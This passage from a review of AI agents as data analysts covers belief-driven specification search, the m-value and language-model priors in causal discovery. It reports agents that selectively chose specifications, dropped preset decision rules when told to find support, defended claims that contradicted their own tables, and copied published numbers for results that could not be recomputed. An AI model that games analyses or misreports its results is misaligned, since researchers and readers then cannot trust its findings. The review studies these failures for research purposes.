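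The two groups still differed by 0.008, in the direction of their beliefs. The original gap was 0.012 larger, probably because the real data gives agents more to choose from, as different measures of immigration are related to welfare attitudes in consistently different ways. A real effect alone could not have produced the extra 0.012, because both groups analysed the same data in each test.

The 0.008 is a difference between averages, not a false positive rate, which would be the share of agents that reported a significant effect on the shuffled data. The p-value for the gap, one in a million, accounts only for variation among agents that analysed one shuffled dataset, and another shuffle could give a larger or smaller gap. A tester could measure the false positive rate by shuffling the data many times and counting the significant findings under each belief and under a neutral prompt. The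 neutral prompt would also show which of the two beliefs changes the results.

### Exploration and selection

Because the agents logged all 100 models, the researchers could see where the gap came from. In the first round, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results on all four questions. The gap widened over the next nine rounds as the agents explored different specifications, and widened again when each agent selected its finding. Both exploration and selection contributed substantially on every question.

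One important choice was whether to measure immigration by the stock, which is the share of residents born abroad, or the flow, which is the rate of net arrivals. Estimates based on the stock were mostly negative, while those based on the flow were more likely to be positive. The odds of using the flow were 2.2 times as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration agents.

The agents' notes show a subtler bias in deciding which results needed more checking. Two agents with opposite beliefs got almost the same negative estimates from simple models. The anti-immigration agent recorded them as a consistent finding. The pro-immigration agent suspected that other differences between countries had distorted the result, and decided to compare each country only with itself over time. This was a reasonable next step, and it did not favour the answer the agent preferred, since across all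 the agents' models it made positive estimates slightly less likely.

A pipeline could remove the agent's selection step by having the agent report the average of all its models or having a program choose one by a fixed rule. Neither would undo the effect of exploration, because the belief has already influenced which models the agent produced.

### Why the final report gives little away

Miao and colleagues had reviewers check the chosen analyses for major methodological errors. An AI reviewer, running on a different model from the analysts, passed 137 of 160 (86%). Three people with PhD-level statistical training each judged a sample of 40, and a majority passed 31 (78%). The AI reviewer's pass rates did not differ significantly between analysts given opposite beliefs. The gaps in estimates come only from analyses that passed the AI review, so catching obvious errors would not have removed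 the gaps.

The reviewers received a summary of the chosen specification but not the 99 alternatives, so even a perfect reviewer could not have told that an agent had chosen the stock measure after seeing the results from the flow measure.

The reviews are weaker evidence that the analyses were sound. Another AI agent had already audited the analyses and repaired some of their statistical methods, so the pass rate describes corrected work. The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on only 28 of the 40 analyses (70%), which is about the agreement expected by chance between two unrelated sets of verdicts with pass rates of 86% and 78%. The human reviewers did not agree closely with one another either. Some of the analyses that passed may therefore contain serious errors, and a final report may not reliably reveal ordinary mistakes or selective searching.

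A reviewer with the full record has a better chance of catching a biased analysis. In Bertran and colleagues' experiments, an AI auditor read every step of each analysis. It excluded 53 to 57% of the runs in which the prompt had told the agent to search for supporting evidence, compared with 21 to 23% of the others. The exclusions reduced the effect of those prompts but did not eliminate it.

### The m-value

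Miao and colleagues propose a number that shows how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that somebody could have run. A p-value keeps the analysis fixed and asks how often chance in the data would produce a result at least as extreme if there were no effect. The m-value keeps the data fixed and varies the analysis:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one) and (share with a result at or above it)

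The researchers estimate these shares with a method they call Agentic Bootstrap. They give agents opposing and neutral beliefs, record every specification the agents try, and discard those that fail the AI review. For the immigration question, 60 agents produced about 6,000 specifications for about $100, and 4,392 passed the review. One human analysis had a Z-statistic of −12.2 and an m-value of 0.03, so about 1.5% of the agents' specifications that passed, or 66, gave a result at least as low.

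If human analysts chose at random from the same set of analyses, 5% of their results would have an m-value below 0.05. In fact, 13.5% of 897 specifications were below 0.05. Among statistically significant results, 40% of the humans' were below 0.05, compared with 17% of the agents'.

Selective reporting could explain this excess, but so could ordinary differences between human and agent methods. About 20% of the human specifications used model types that the agents never tried. Rebuilding the reference set with Codex changed few of the classifications, which shows that the two agents try similar analyses, but not that people do.

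A low m-value means that a result depends on unusual choices, but not that those choices were wrong, since the best analysis may be one that few agents think of. The m-value also does not correct the estimate. If most agents make the same mistake, a result with that mistake will look typical and a correct one will look extreme.

The m-value is also poorly suited to catching the moderate, consistent bias that the belief experiment found. It is better at catching results from the far edge of the possible analyses. The middle 95% of the agents' estimates spans 0.040, so two reports that differ by 0.020 because of opposite beliefs can both lie well inside that range. Two thirds of the agents in the reference set had one of those beliefs, which probably widened the range.

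### Why other experiments found smaller effects

Miao and colleagues cite two studies in which a directional prompt alone had only a modest effect. One is a working paper by Asher and colleagues, *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* The other is by Bertran and colleagues, who ran 4,946 analyses with four models on three questions, such as whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Agents that expected the hypothesis to be true were only slightly more likely to declare it supported than agents that expected it to be false.

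Alizadeh and colleagues found an even smaller effect on the immigration data. They told 20 Claude Code agents and 20 Codex agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The average estimate went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both types of agent, slightly away from the belief.

| | Miao and colleagues | Bertran and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
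|---|---|---|---|
| **Comparison** | Two opposite beliefs | Two opposite beliefs and a neutral prompt | One belief and a neutral prompt |
| **Search** | 100 models in ten rounds | Left to the agent | Left to the agent |
| **Result measured** | One model chosen from the 100 | Whether the agent called the hypothesis supported | Average of all models, and the agent's conclusion |
| **Effect of belief alone** | Clear | Modest | None detected |

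The forced search is probably the main reason for the difference. In the first study, opposite beliefs made almost no difference after one round, so an agent that stopped there would have seemed unbiased. Each round also began with a reminder to recall the assigned perspective, and the pro-immigration prompt described a scientist who approaches empirical analysis from that perspective, so these agents received more encouragement than agents told a belief once. None of the experiments varied the number of rounds and the reminders separately, so their separate effects are unknown.

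Bertran and colleagues fixed the quantity to be estimated, but this is a less likely explanation because the gap remained when that quantity was fixed in the first study.

Alizadeh and colleagues averaged over all models, including those the agent decided not to emphasise, so their measure cannot show selection. Selection can show up in the agents' conclusions, but 20 runs give little precision. With the anti-immigration belief, the number of Claude Code runs that supported the hypothesis rose from 2 to 5, which is compatible with no effect and with an increase of more than 30 percentage points.

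### Asking for a result

Explicit instructions to find support have much larger effects than beliefs. The strongest prompt in Bertran and colleagues' study told agents to maximise the evidence for the hypothesis by any means. The share of runs that declared the hypothesis supported was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with this prompt than with the sceptical one, depending on the dataset.

Alizadeh and colleagues told agents to try defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis. Claude Code then supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2 under a neutral prompt, while the share of its statistical models with a significant negative effect rose only from 19% to 26%. Codex went from 3 supporting runs to 5. Claude Code mainly changed by no longer applying a predetermined rule, such as requiring four of six estimates to be negative and significant. Half of its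 conclusions cited such a rule under the neutral prompt, but only 2 of 20 did under the new one. A pipeline could guard against this by setting the rule beforehand and having a program apply it.

Two analyses can reach opposite conclusions even when their estimates are compatible. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) told one agent to find a link between vitamin D and depression and another to find none, using the same health survey. The first reported that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for every 10 additional units of vitamin D. The second reported no link, with an estimate of +0.005 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.050 to +0.060. The first agent's estimate lies inside that interval, so the second agent had found a less precise analysis that did not contradict the first. Fa and Culjak recommend that agents try to disprove a claim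 before anyone publishes it, but their demonstration did not test whether this helps.

A published result can also give a model a belief about the answer. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) asked agents to recompute 221 results from the original data and code. Ten of these could not be recomputed because material was missing. Without the published paper, Claude Code and Codex recognised all ten as impossible to recompute. With the paper, they recognised only 63% and 90% of them, respectively, because they sometimes copied the published number. Both agents' overall accuracy rose slightly when they had the paper, so the drop was not visible in that figure.

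The researchers then added an instruction to favour results that match the paper. Codex recognised only 60% of the impossible tasks, but Claude Code recognised 70%, slightly more than with the paper alone. The study compares Claude Code's 70% with the 100% it recognised without the paper, which makes the instruction look harmful even though the paper itself accounts for the drop.

### A planted falsehood in particle physics

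The truth is mostly unknown for these social science questions. *Position* (Eulig, 2026) used a physics simulation in which agents could check a planted belief directly. The simulation shows how light from two kinds of particle, muons and electrons, reaches a detector in ice. The agents had to find a feature of the light's arrival times that tells the two apart.

One version of the prompt contained two background claims. The first was that arrival times are more spread out for muons than for electrons. This is true at 20 and 25 metres, but at 10 metres the spread is about equal. The second was that electrons produce a larger share of early light, which is false. At 10 and 20 metres, the share of light arriving within a nanosecond of the first photon is about twice as large for muons.

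All five Claude Opus 4.6 agents that received this prompt rejected the false claim after looking at their data. One of them then chose the spread of arrival times as its best measure and defended it with claims that contradicted its own tables. It said that muons had a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds, but its figure at 10 metres was 6.73, barely above the figure for electrons. It also dismissed the share of early light, claiming that the direction of the difference was unstable, although the direction was stable in its results for the one-nanosecond window.

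Two Gemini agents received the same prompt and also rejected the false claim. One of them then called the spread a robust indicator, although its results at 25 metres pointed the other way. Agents can make this kind of mistake without a planted belief. When the prompt had no background claims and left the method open, three of five Claude agents defended explanations that their data contradicted.

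A count of rejected beliefs would give all seven agents a perfect score. Even as a measure of resistance to false beliefs, it shows little:

- With five successes in five runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%.
- The prompt told the agents to calculate both quantities, so the evidence against the false claim was bound to appear. An agent in a working pipeline may have to think of the test itself.
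- An agent that rejected every suggestion would get the same score. A matched control with a true claim would expose this.
- The count leaves out the claims that the agent makes afterwards. The Claude agent that contradicted its own tables had chosen the measure favoured by the half-true claim in the prompt, which the count does not cover.

Eulig suggests using an agent's explanation to make a prediction for conditions the agent did not use as evidence, such as another distance, and comparing that prediction with the simulation. Across all prompts, agents reached a plausible result with a wrong explanation in seven cases, and this check flagged four of them. A second check, which requires knowing a correct measure in advance, flagged the other three. Eulig designed both checks after classifying the cases, so they still need to be tested on new ones, including cases with sound explanations,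 which they should not flag.

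## Wrong priors supplied by a model to a statistical method

A language model can also supply a prior to a statistical method, which then makes the decision. The main example is causal discovery, which uses data to draw a graph with an arrow for each direct influence of one variable on another. A false positive is an arrow for an influence that does not exist, and a false negative is a missing arrow for a real one.

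When two variables are correlated, "X causes Y" and "Y causes X" can fit the data equally well (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025, *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*). The data often leave the causal direction open, and a language model can suggest one from the variables' names.

### Three ways to use a prior

Srivastava and colleagues add a language model's prior to the PC algorithm as a fixed rule. PC starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes a link when it finds that the two variables are independent once certain other variables are taken into account. In the modified version, PC cannot remove any link that the language model proposed, even if the data show independence.

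A prior can also enter as a penalty of fixed weight. The method searches for links that fit the data well and adds a penalty for each one, which is smaller for links that the prior favours. Strong evidence can outweigh the penalty, but the method gives the prior the same weight whether it is good or bad.

In the third approach, the method learns from the data how much weight to give the prior. *PRCD-MAP* (Shan and Zhou, 2026) does this for time series and compares the result with trusting the prior fully and with using no prior.

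### Priors of a chosen accuracy

To test these approaches, researchers generate data from a known graph and randomly alter the graph to make a prior. At an accuracy of 0.9, each possible link in the prior has a 90% chance of matching the known graph. A method that ignores the prior should give a flat line when its results are plotted against accuracy, so the plot shows how accurate a prior must be to help.

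A prior with an accuracy of 0.9 can still suggest more false arrows than real ones. Shan and Zhou's standard test has 20 variables, so there are 380 possible arrows. If 15% of the pairs are linked, about 28 of those arrows are real. The prior would favour about 26 of the real arrows and 35 that do not exist.

### How the method adjusts its trust

Shan and Zhou adjust each prior probability P with a trust level τ:

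adjusted prior = σ(τ × logit P)

The logit converts a probability into the logarithm of its odds, and σ converts it back. The formula therefore raises the odds to the power τ. A probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. With τ at 0.5, the odds become 3 to 1, which is a probability of 0.75.

The sparsity penalty, which removes weak links, has a weight of 1.5 minus the adjusted prior. The table shows the effect on a link with a prior of 0.9.

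| Trust τ | Adjusted prior | Sparsity weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (maximum) | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

At τ = 0, every link has the same weight and the prior has no effect. A second penalty, which shrinks large link strengths, uses the adjusted prior in a similar way.

The method alternates between estimating the link strengths with τ fixed and updating τ with the strengths fixed. One term in the update pushes τ up if the links that the prior supports also have large estimated strengths. Two other terms limit τ, one of them by pulling it towards 0.5. In the full version, a small neural network sets a separate τ for each link, using that link and its neighbours (links that share a cause or an effect with it). If the data support the prior on neighbouring links, that link's τ rises.

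This procedure is partly circular, because the prior influences the estimated strengths that the method then uses to evaluate the prior. Shan and Zhou checked for overfitting by estimating the links from one half of the data and calculating part of the trust score on the other. The trust score changed by at most 0.04 on average. But the prior had also influenced the estimates from the first half, so this check cannot rule out that a prior raises its own trust score.

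Shan and Zhou applied the method to monthly electricity use in 37 Chinese industrial sectors, with a prior from a language model, and trust in the prior rose to its maximum in all five runs. They consider this appropriate because the data were too scarce to determine much on their own. But a wrong prior is also hardest to detect when data are scarce, and this one cannot be checked against the true graph, which is unknown.

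### What the safety guarantee covers

Shan and Zhou prove that learned trust is safe on average. Over many priors generated in the same way, its expected error exceeds that of ignoring the prior by at most a margin ε. For random priors of accuracy a, the main part of the margin is bounded by:

C × a(1 − a) × d² / T

Here d is the number of variables, T is the number of time points and C is a constant. Five times as much data makes this bound one fifth as large.

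The proof assumes that the prior's errors on different links are independent. It also requires enough data for the number of links, a process whose behaviour does not change over time, and independent noise in each variable. The definition of safety allows priors generated in other ways, including by repeatedly prompting language models, but the proof that trust falls to its minimum for an uninformative prior relies on random errors cancelling out.

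The "error" in the guarantee measures how well the estimated links fit the data, so a graph with false links can fit almost as well as the true one. The constant is also hard to determine. With 500 time points, Shan and Zhou give a worst-case value of 5.0 for the bound, which they compare with an accuracy scale that ends at 1, but they estimate the practical value at about 0.045.

### Results with random errors

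The table shows the method's AUROC when the prior's errors were random. AUROC is the chance that the method scores a randomly chosen real link higher than a randomly chosen absent one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Prior accuracy | Time points | Prior ignored | Learned trust | Full trust (τ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 50 | 0.652 | 0.588 | 0.546 |
| 0.4 | 500 | 0.932 | 0.893 | 0.780 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 0.665 | 0.687 | 0.676 |
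| 0.6 | 500 | 0.933 | 0.890 | 0.885 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 0.688 | 0.792 | 0.814 |
| 0.9 | 500 | 0.934 | 0.953 | 0.945 |

Learned trust limits the harm from a bad prior but does not remove it. With a prior accuracy of 0.4 and 500 time points, full trust did 0.152 worse than ignoring the prior, and learned trust did 0.039 worse. Ignoring the prior was better at all five sample sizes tested at this accuracy, from 20 to 500 time points, and also at an accuracy of 0.6 with 500 time points. The guarantee concerns fit and allows a margin, so a "safe" prior can still make the graph worse.

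A good prior helped most when data were scarce. A prior with an accuracy of 0.9 raised the score by about 0.10 with 50 time points and 0.02 with 500. In another experiment with 500 time points, averaged over several prior accuracies and four kinds of noise, the method scored 0.920 without a prior and 0.907 with one.

The values in the "prior ignored" column should not depend on the prior's accuracy, but with 50 time points they rise from 0.652 to 0.688. The minimum trust is 0.001 rather than zero, so the prior may still decide the order of links with nearly equal scores. A control should omit the prior entirely.

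### Fixed rules under wrong priors

Fixed rules do well with an accurate prior and very badly with a poor one. Shan and Zhou tested this on data without a time order, using NOTEARS, an established method. They counted the links one would have to add, remove or reverse to get the true graph.

| Prior accuracy | NOTEARS, no prior | NOTEARS, prior as a fixed rule | Learned trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 31 | 159 | 24 |
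| 0.6 | 31 | 23 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 31 | 3 | 6 |

The last column comes from a different fitting method, so not all of its advantage is due to learned trust. A cleaner comparison is within Shan and Zhou's own method, where replacing the soft prior with a fixed rule at an accuracy of 0.6 lowered AUROC by 0.156 on one simulated dataset and by 0.280 on another.

Srivastava and colleagues nevertheless obtained good results with their fixed rule and a prior from a language model. One test used simulated data and a graph, drawn by medical experts, of how COVID-19 affects breathing, with 20 links between 11 variables. Based on the reported precision and recall, the language model alone found 9 of the 20 links and proposed about 1 false one, while PC alone found 1 link. Combining them found 16 but raised the number of false links to about 9.

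The results on Swedish bus delays call for more caution. The model's own graph contained about 12 wrong links, which the rule should have preserved, but the combined graph contained only about 4. The description of the method does not explain how the others disappeared.

### Wrong claims that there is no link

A prior can also rule out a link. For the bus data, experts had listed impossible links. When the researchers forced PC to leave these out, precision rose from 0.64 to 0.70 and recall did not change.

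For the COVID-19 graph and a graph about Alzheimer's disease, they made a noisier version by treating links that the language model had not proposed as impossible. Forbidding a random half of these links lowered recall from 0.70 to about 0.55 on both graphs. The model had proposed fewer than half of the real links, so the links it left out included many real ones. A pipeline that treats omitted links as impossible wrongly excludes these real links, even though the model never ruled them out.

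Srivastava and colleagues also tried to use data to correct the combined graph, removing links according to a test of independence. Removing a quarter of the links lowered F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, from 0.71 to 0.52 on the COVID-19 graph. They conclude that it is better to keep the links. But as they describe the procedure, it removed the links with the lowest p-values, which the data support most strongly. The results are consistent with this, since about six real links were removed and only one false one. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether data can correct a model's mistakes.

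### Priors from real language models

Shan and Zhou also used priors from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on two realistic datasets with known graphs, one about air quality and one about medicine. Each dataset had five priors, made with different prompts.

| Dataset | Language-model prior, learned trust | No prior | PCMCI+, a standard method without priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air quality | 0.693 | 0.626 | 0.570 |
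| Medicine | 0.583 | 0.494 | 0.540 |

The average gain is clear, but a user normally has only one prior. On the air quality data, scores with the five priors ranged from 0.614 to 0.767. Shan and Zhou report that all five beat the version without a prior, but that version scored 0.626, so at least one prior did worse. On the medical data, all five priors did better than no prior.

A third dataset, on traffic, had variables without meaningful names. Shan and Zhou calculated its priors from correlations and similar statistics in the data. The method scored 0.613 with learned trust and 0.611 with no prior, and average trust fell to 0.046. They present this as evidence that the method discards useless suggestions from a language model, but the result does not test a language model's mistakes because the priors did not come from one.

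### Errors that follow a pattern

Independent random errors are the easiest for a method to detect because they are unrelated to the data and to one another. A language model's errors are likely to follow a pattern. For example, its priors may include too many connections overall, or reflect a common misconception about a whole group of variables.

Shan and Zhou tested systematic errors, such as a tendency to propose too many links. By their own figures, systematic errors lowered AUROC by 0.055 to 0.087 compared with random errors at an accuracy of 0.9, although they describe the differences between types of error as at most 0.05.

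In the experiment with random errors, a prior with an accuracy of 0.9 improved the result by 0.056 with 100 time points and by 0.019 with 500. Making the errors systematic lowered the result by 0.075 and 0.055, respectively. This suggests that a 90% accurate prior with systematic errors was worse than no prior once there were at least 100 time points, though the comparison is rough because the figures come from separate sets of runs.

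The researchers also tested "adversarial" errors, chosen to make the prior differ from the truth as much as possible. These did less harm than random errors in 10 of 12 settings, so they were not the worst case.

Plausible errors could be even harder for the method to reject. Ice cream sales and drownings rise together because both increase in hot weather. If a model wrongly proposes that one causes the other and the data do not include temperature, the estimated link will be strong, which will increase the method's trust in the prior. The guarantee does not cover this case because it assumes independent noise. The traffic result is some evidence against this concern, since those priors agreed with correlations in the data and still lost nearly all trust. However, that dataset did not isolate the effect of a hidden cause.

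The average-case guarantee therefore does not cover the errors that matter most with a language model. A direct test would take a model's prior for a known graph, count its false and missing links, and generate many random priors with the same counts. If the model's prior harms the method's results more than nearly all of the random ones do, tests with random errors underestimate the harm from the model's errors.

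### Should a language model decide anything?

A language model's success on a well-known benchmark may come from memory, which is one reason not to give models a deciding role. Srivastava and colleagues found that a model could list all the variables in two standard benchmarks, Child and Alarm, from the benchmark's name alone, which is hard to explain except by memory. A method that relies only on a language model scored an F1 of 0.93 on Asia, an old benchmark graph, but 0.54 on an Alzheimer's graph of similar size that experts published after the model's training. Li and Russo (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, add that models invent plausible but unsupported links, and they cite repeated warnings against using models as sole decision-makers.

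Srivastava and colleagues see the same weakness but favour combining models with data, because even pure recall is useful if it supplies the known part of a new graph. Under their fixed rule, however, the model's output still determines the result for every link the model proposes.

Li and Russo limit the model's role much more strictly. They ask it five times for directions the graph must or must not contain, and keep only those that appear in all five answers. A required direction counts only if the data already indicate a link between the two variables, so the model can orient links but not add them. The method then searches for a set of mutually consistent claims, and strong statistical evidence can override the model's claims.

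Lyu, Turcan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving constraint-based discovery with robust propagation and LLM priors*, use a similar safeguard. They ask the model about each link several times, with the two possible answers in both orders, and keep a direction only if the majority answer is the same in both orders. They then discard any direction that contradicts the independence tests or creates a loop. Their prompt includes results from those tests, so agreement between the model and the data is weaker evidence than in Li and Russo's method, where the model sees only variable names and descriptions.

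Asking a model the same question five times removes unstable answers, but a model that has the direction wrong will probably give the same wrong answer each time. Repeated checks by similar models have the same weakness.

Checks against data are also limited, because an independence test can refute a direction only if the two possible directions imply different patterns of independence. For many links they do not. A model's opinion is most useful for these links, because the tests leave their direction open, but the tests also cannot refute that opinion if it is wrong. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee the correct graph if wrong directions survive its filter. The method also uses the surviving directions to orient neighbouring links, so one wrong direction can lead to others.
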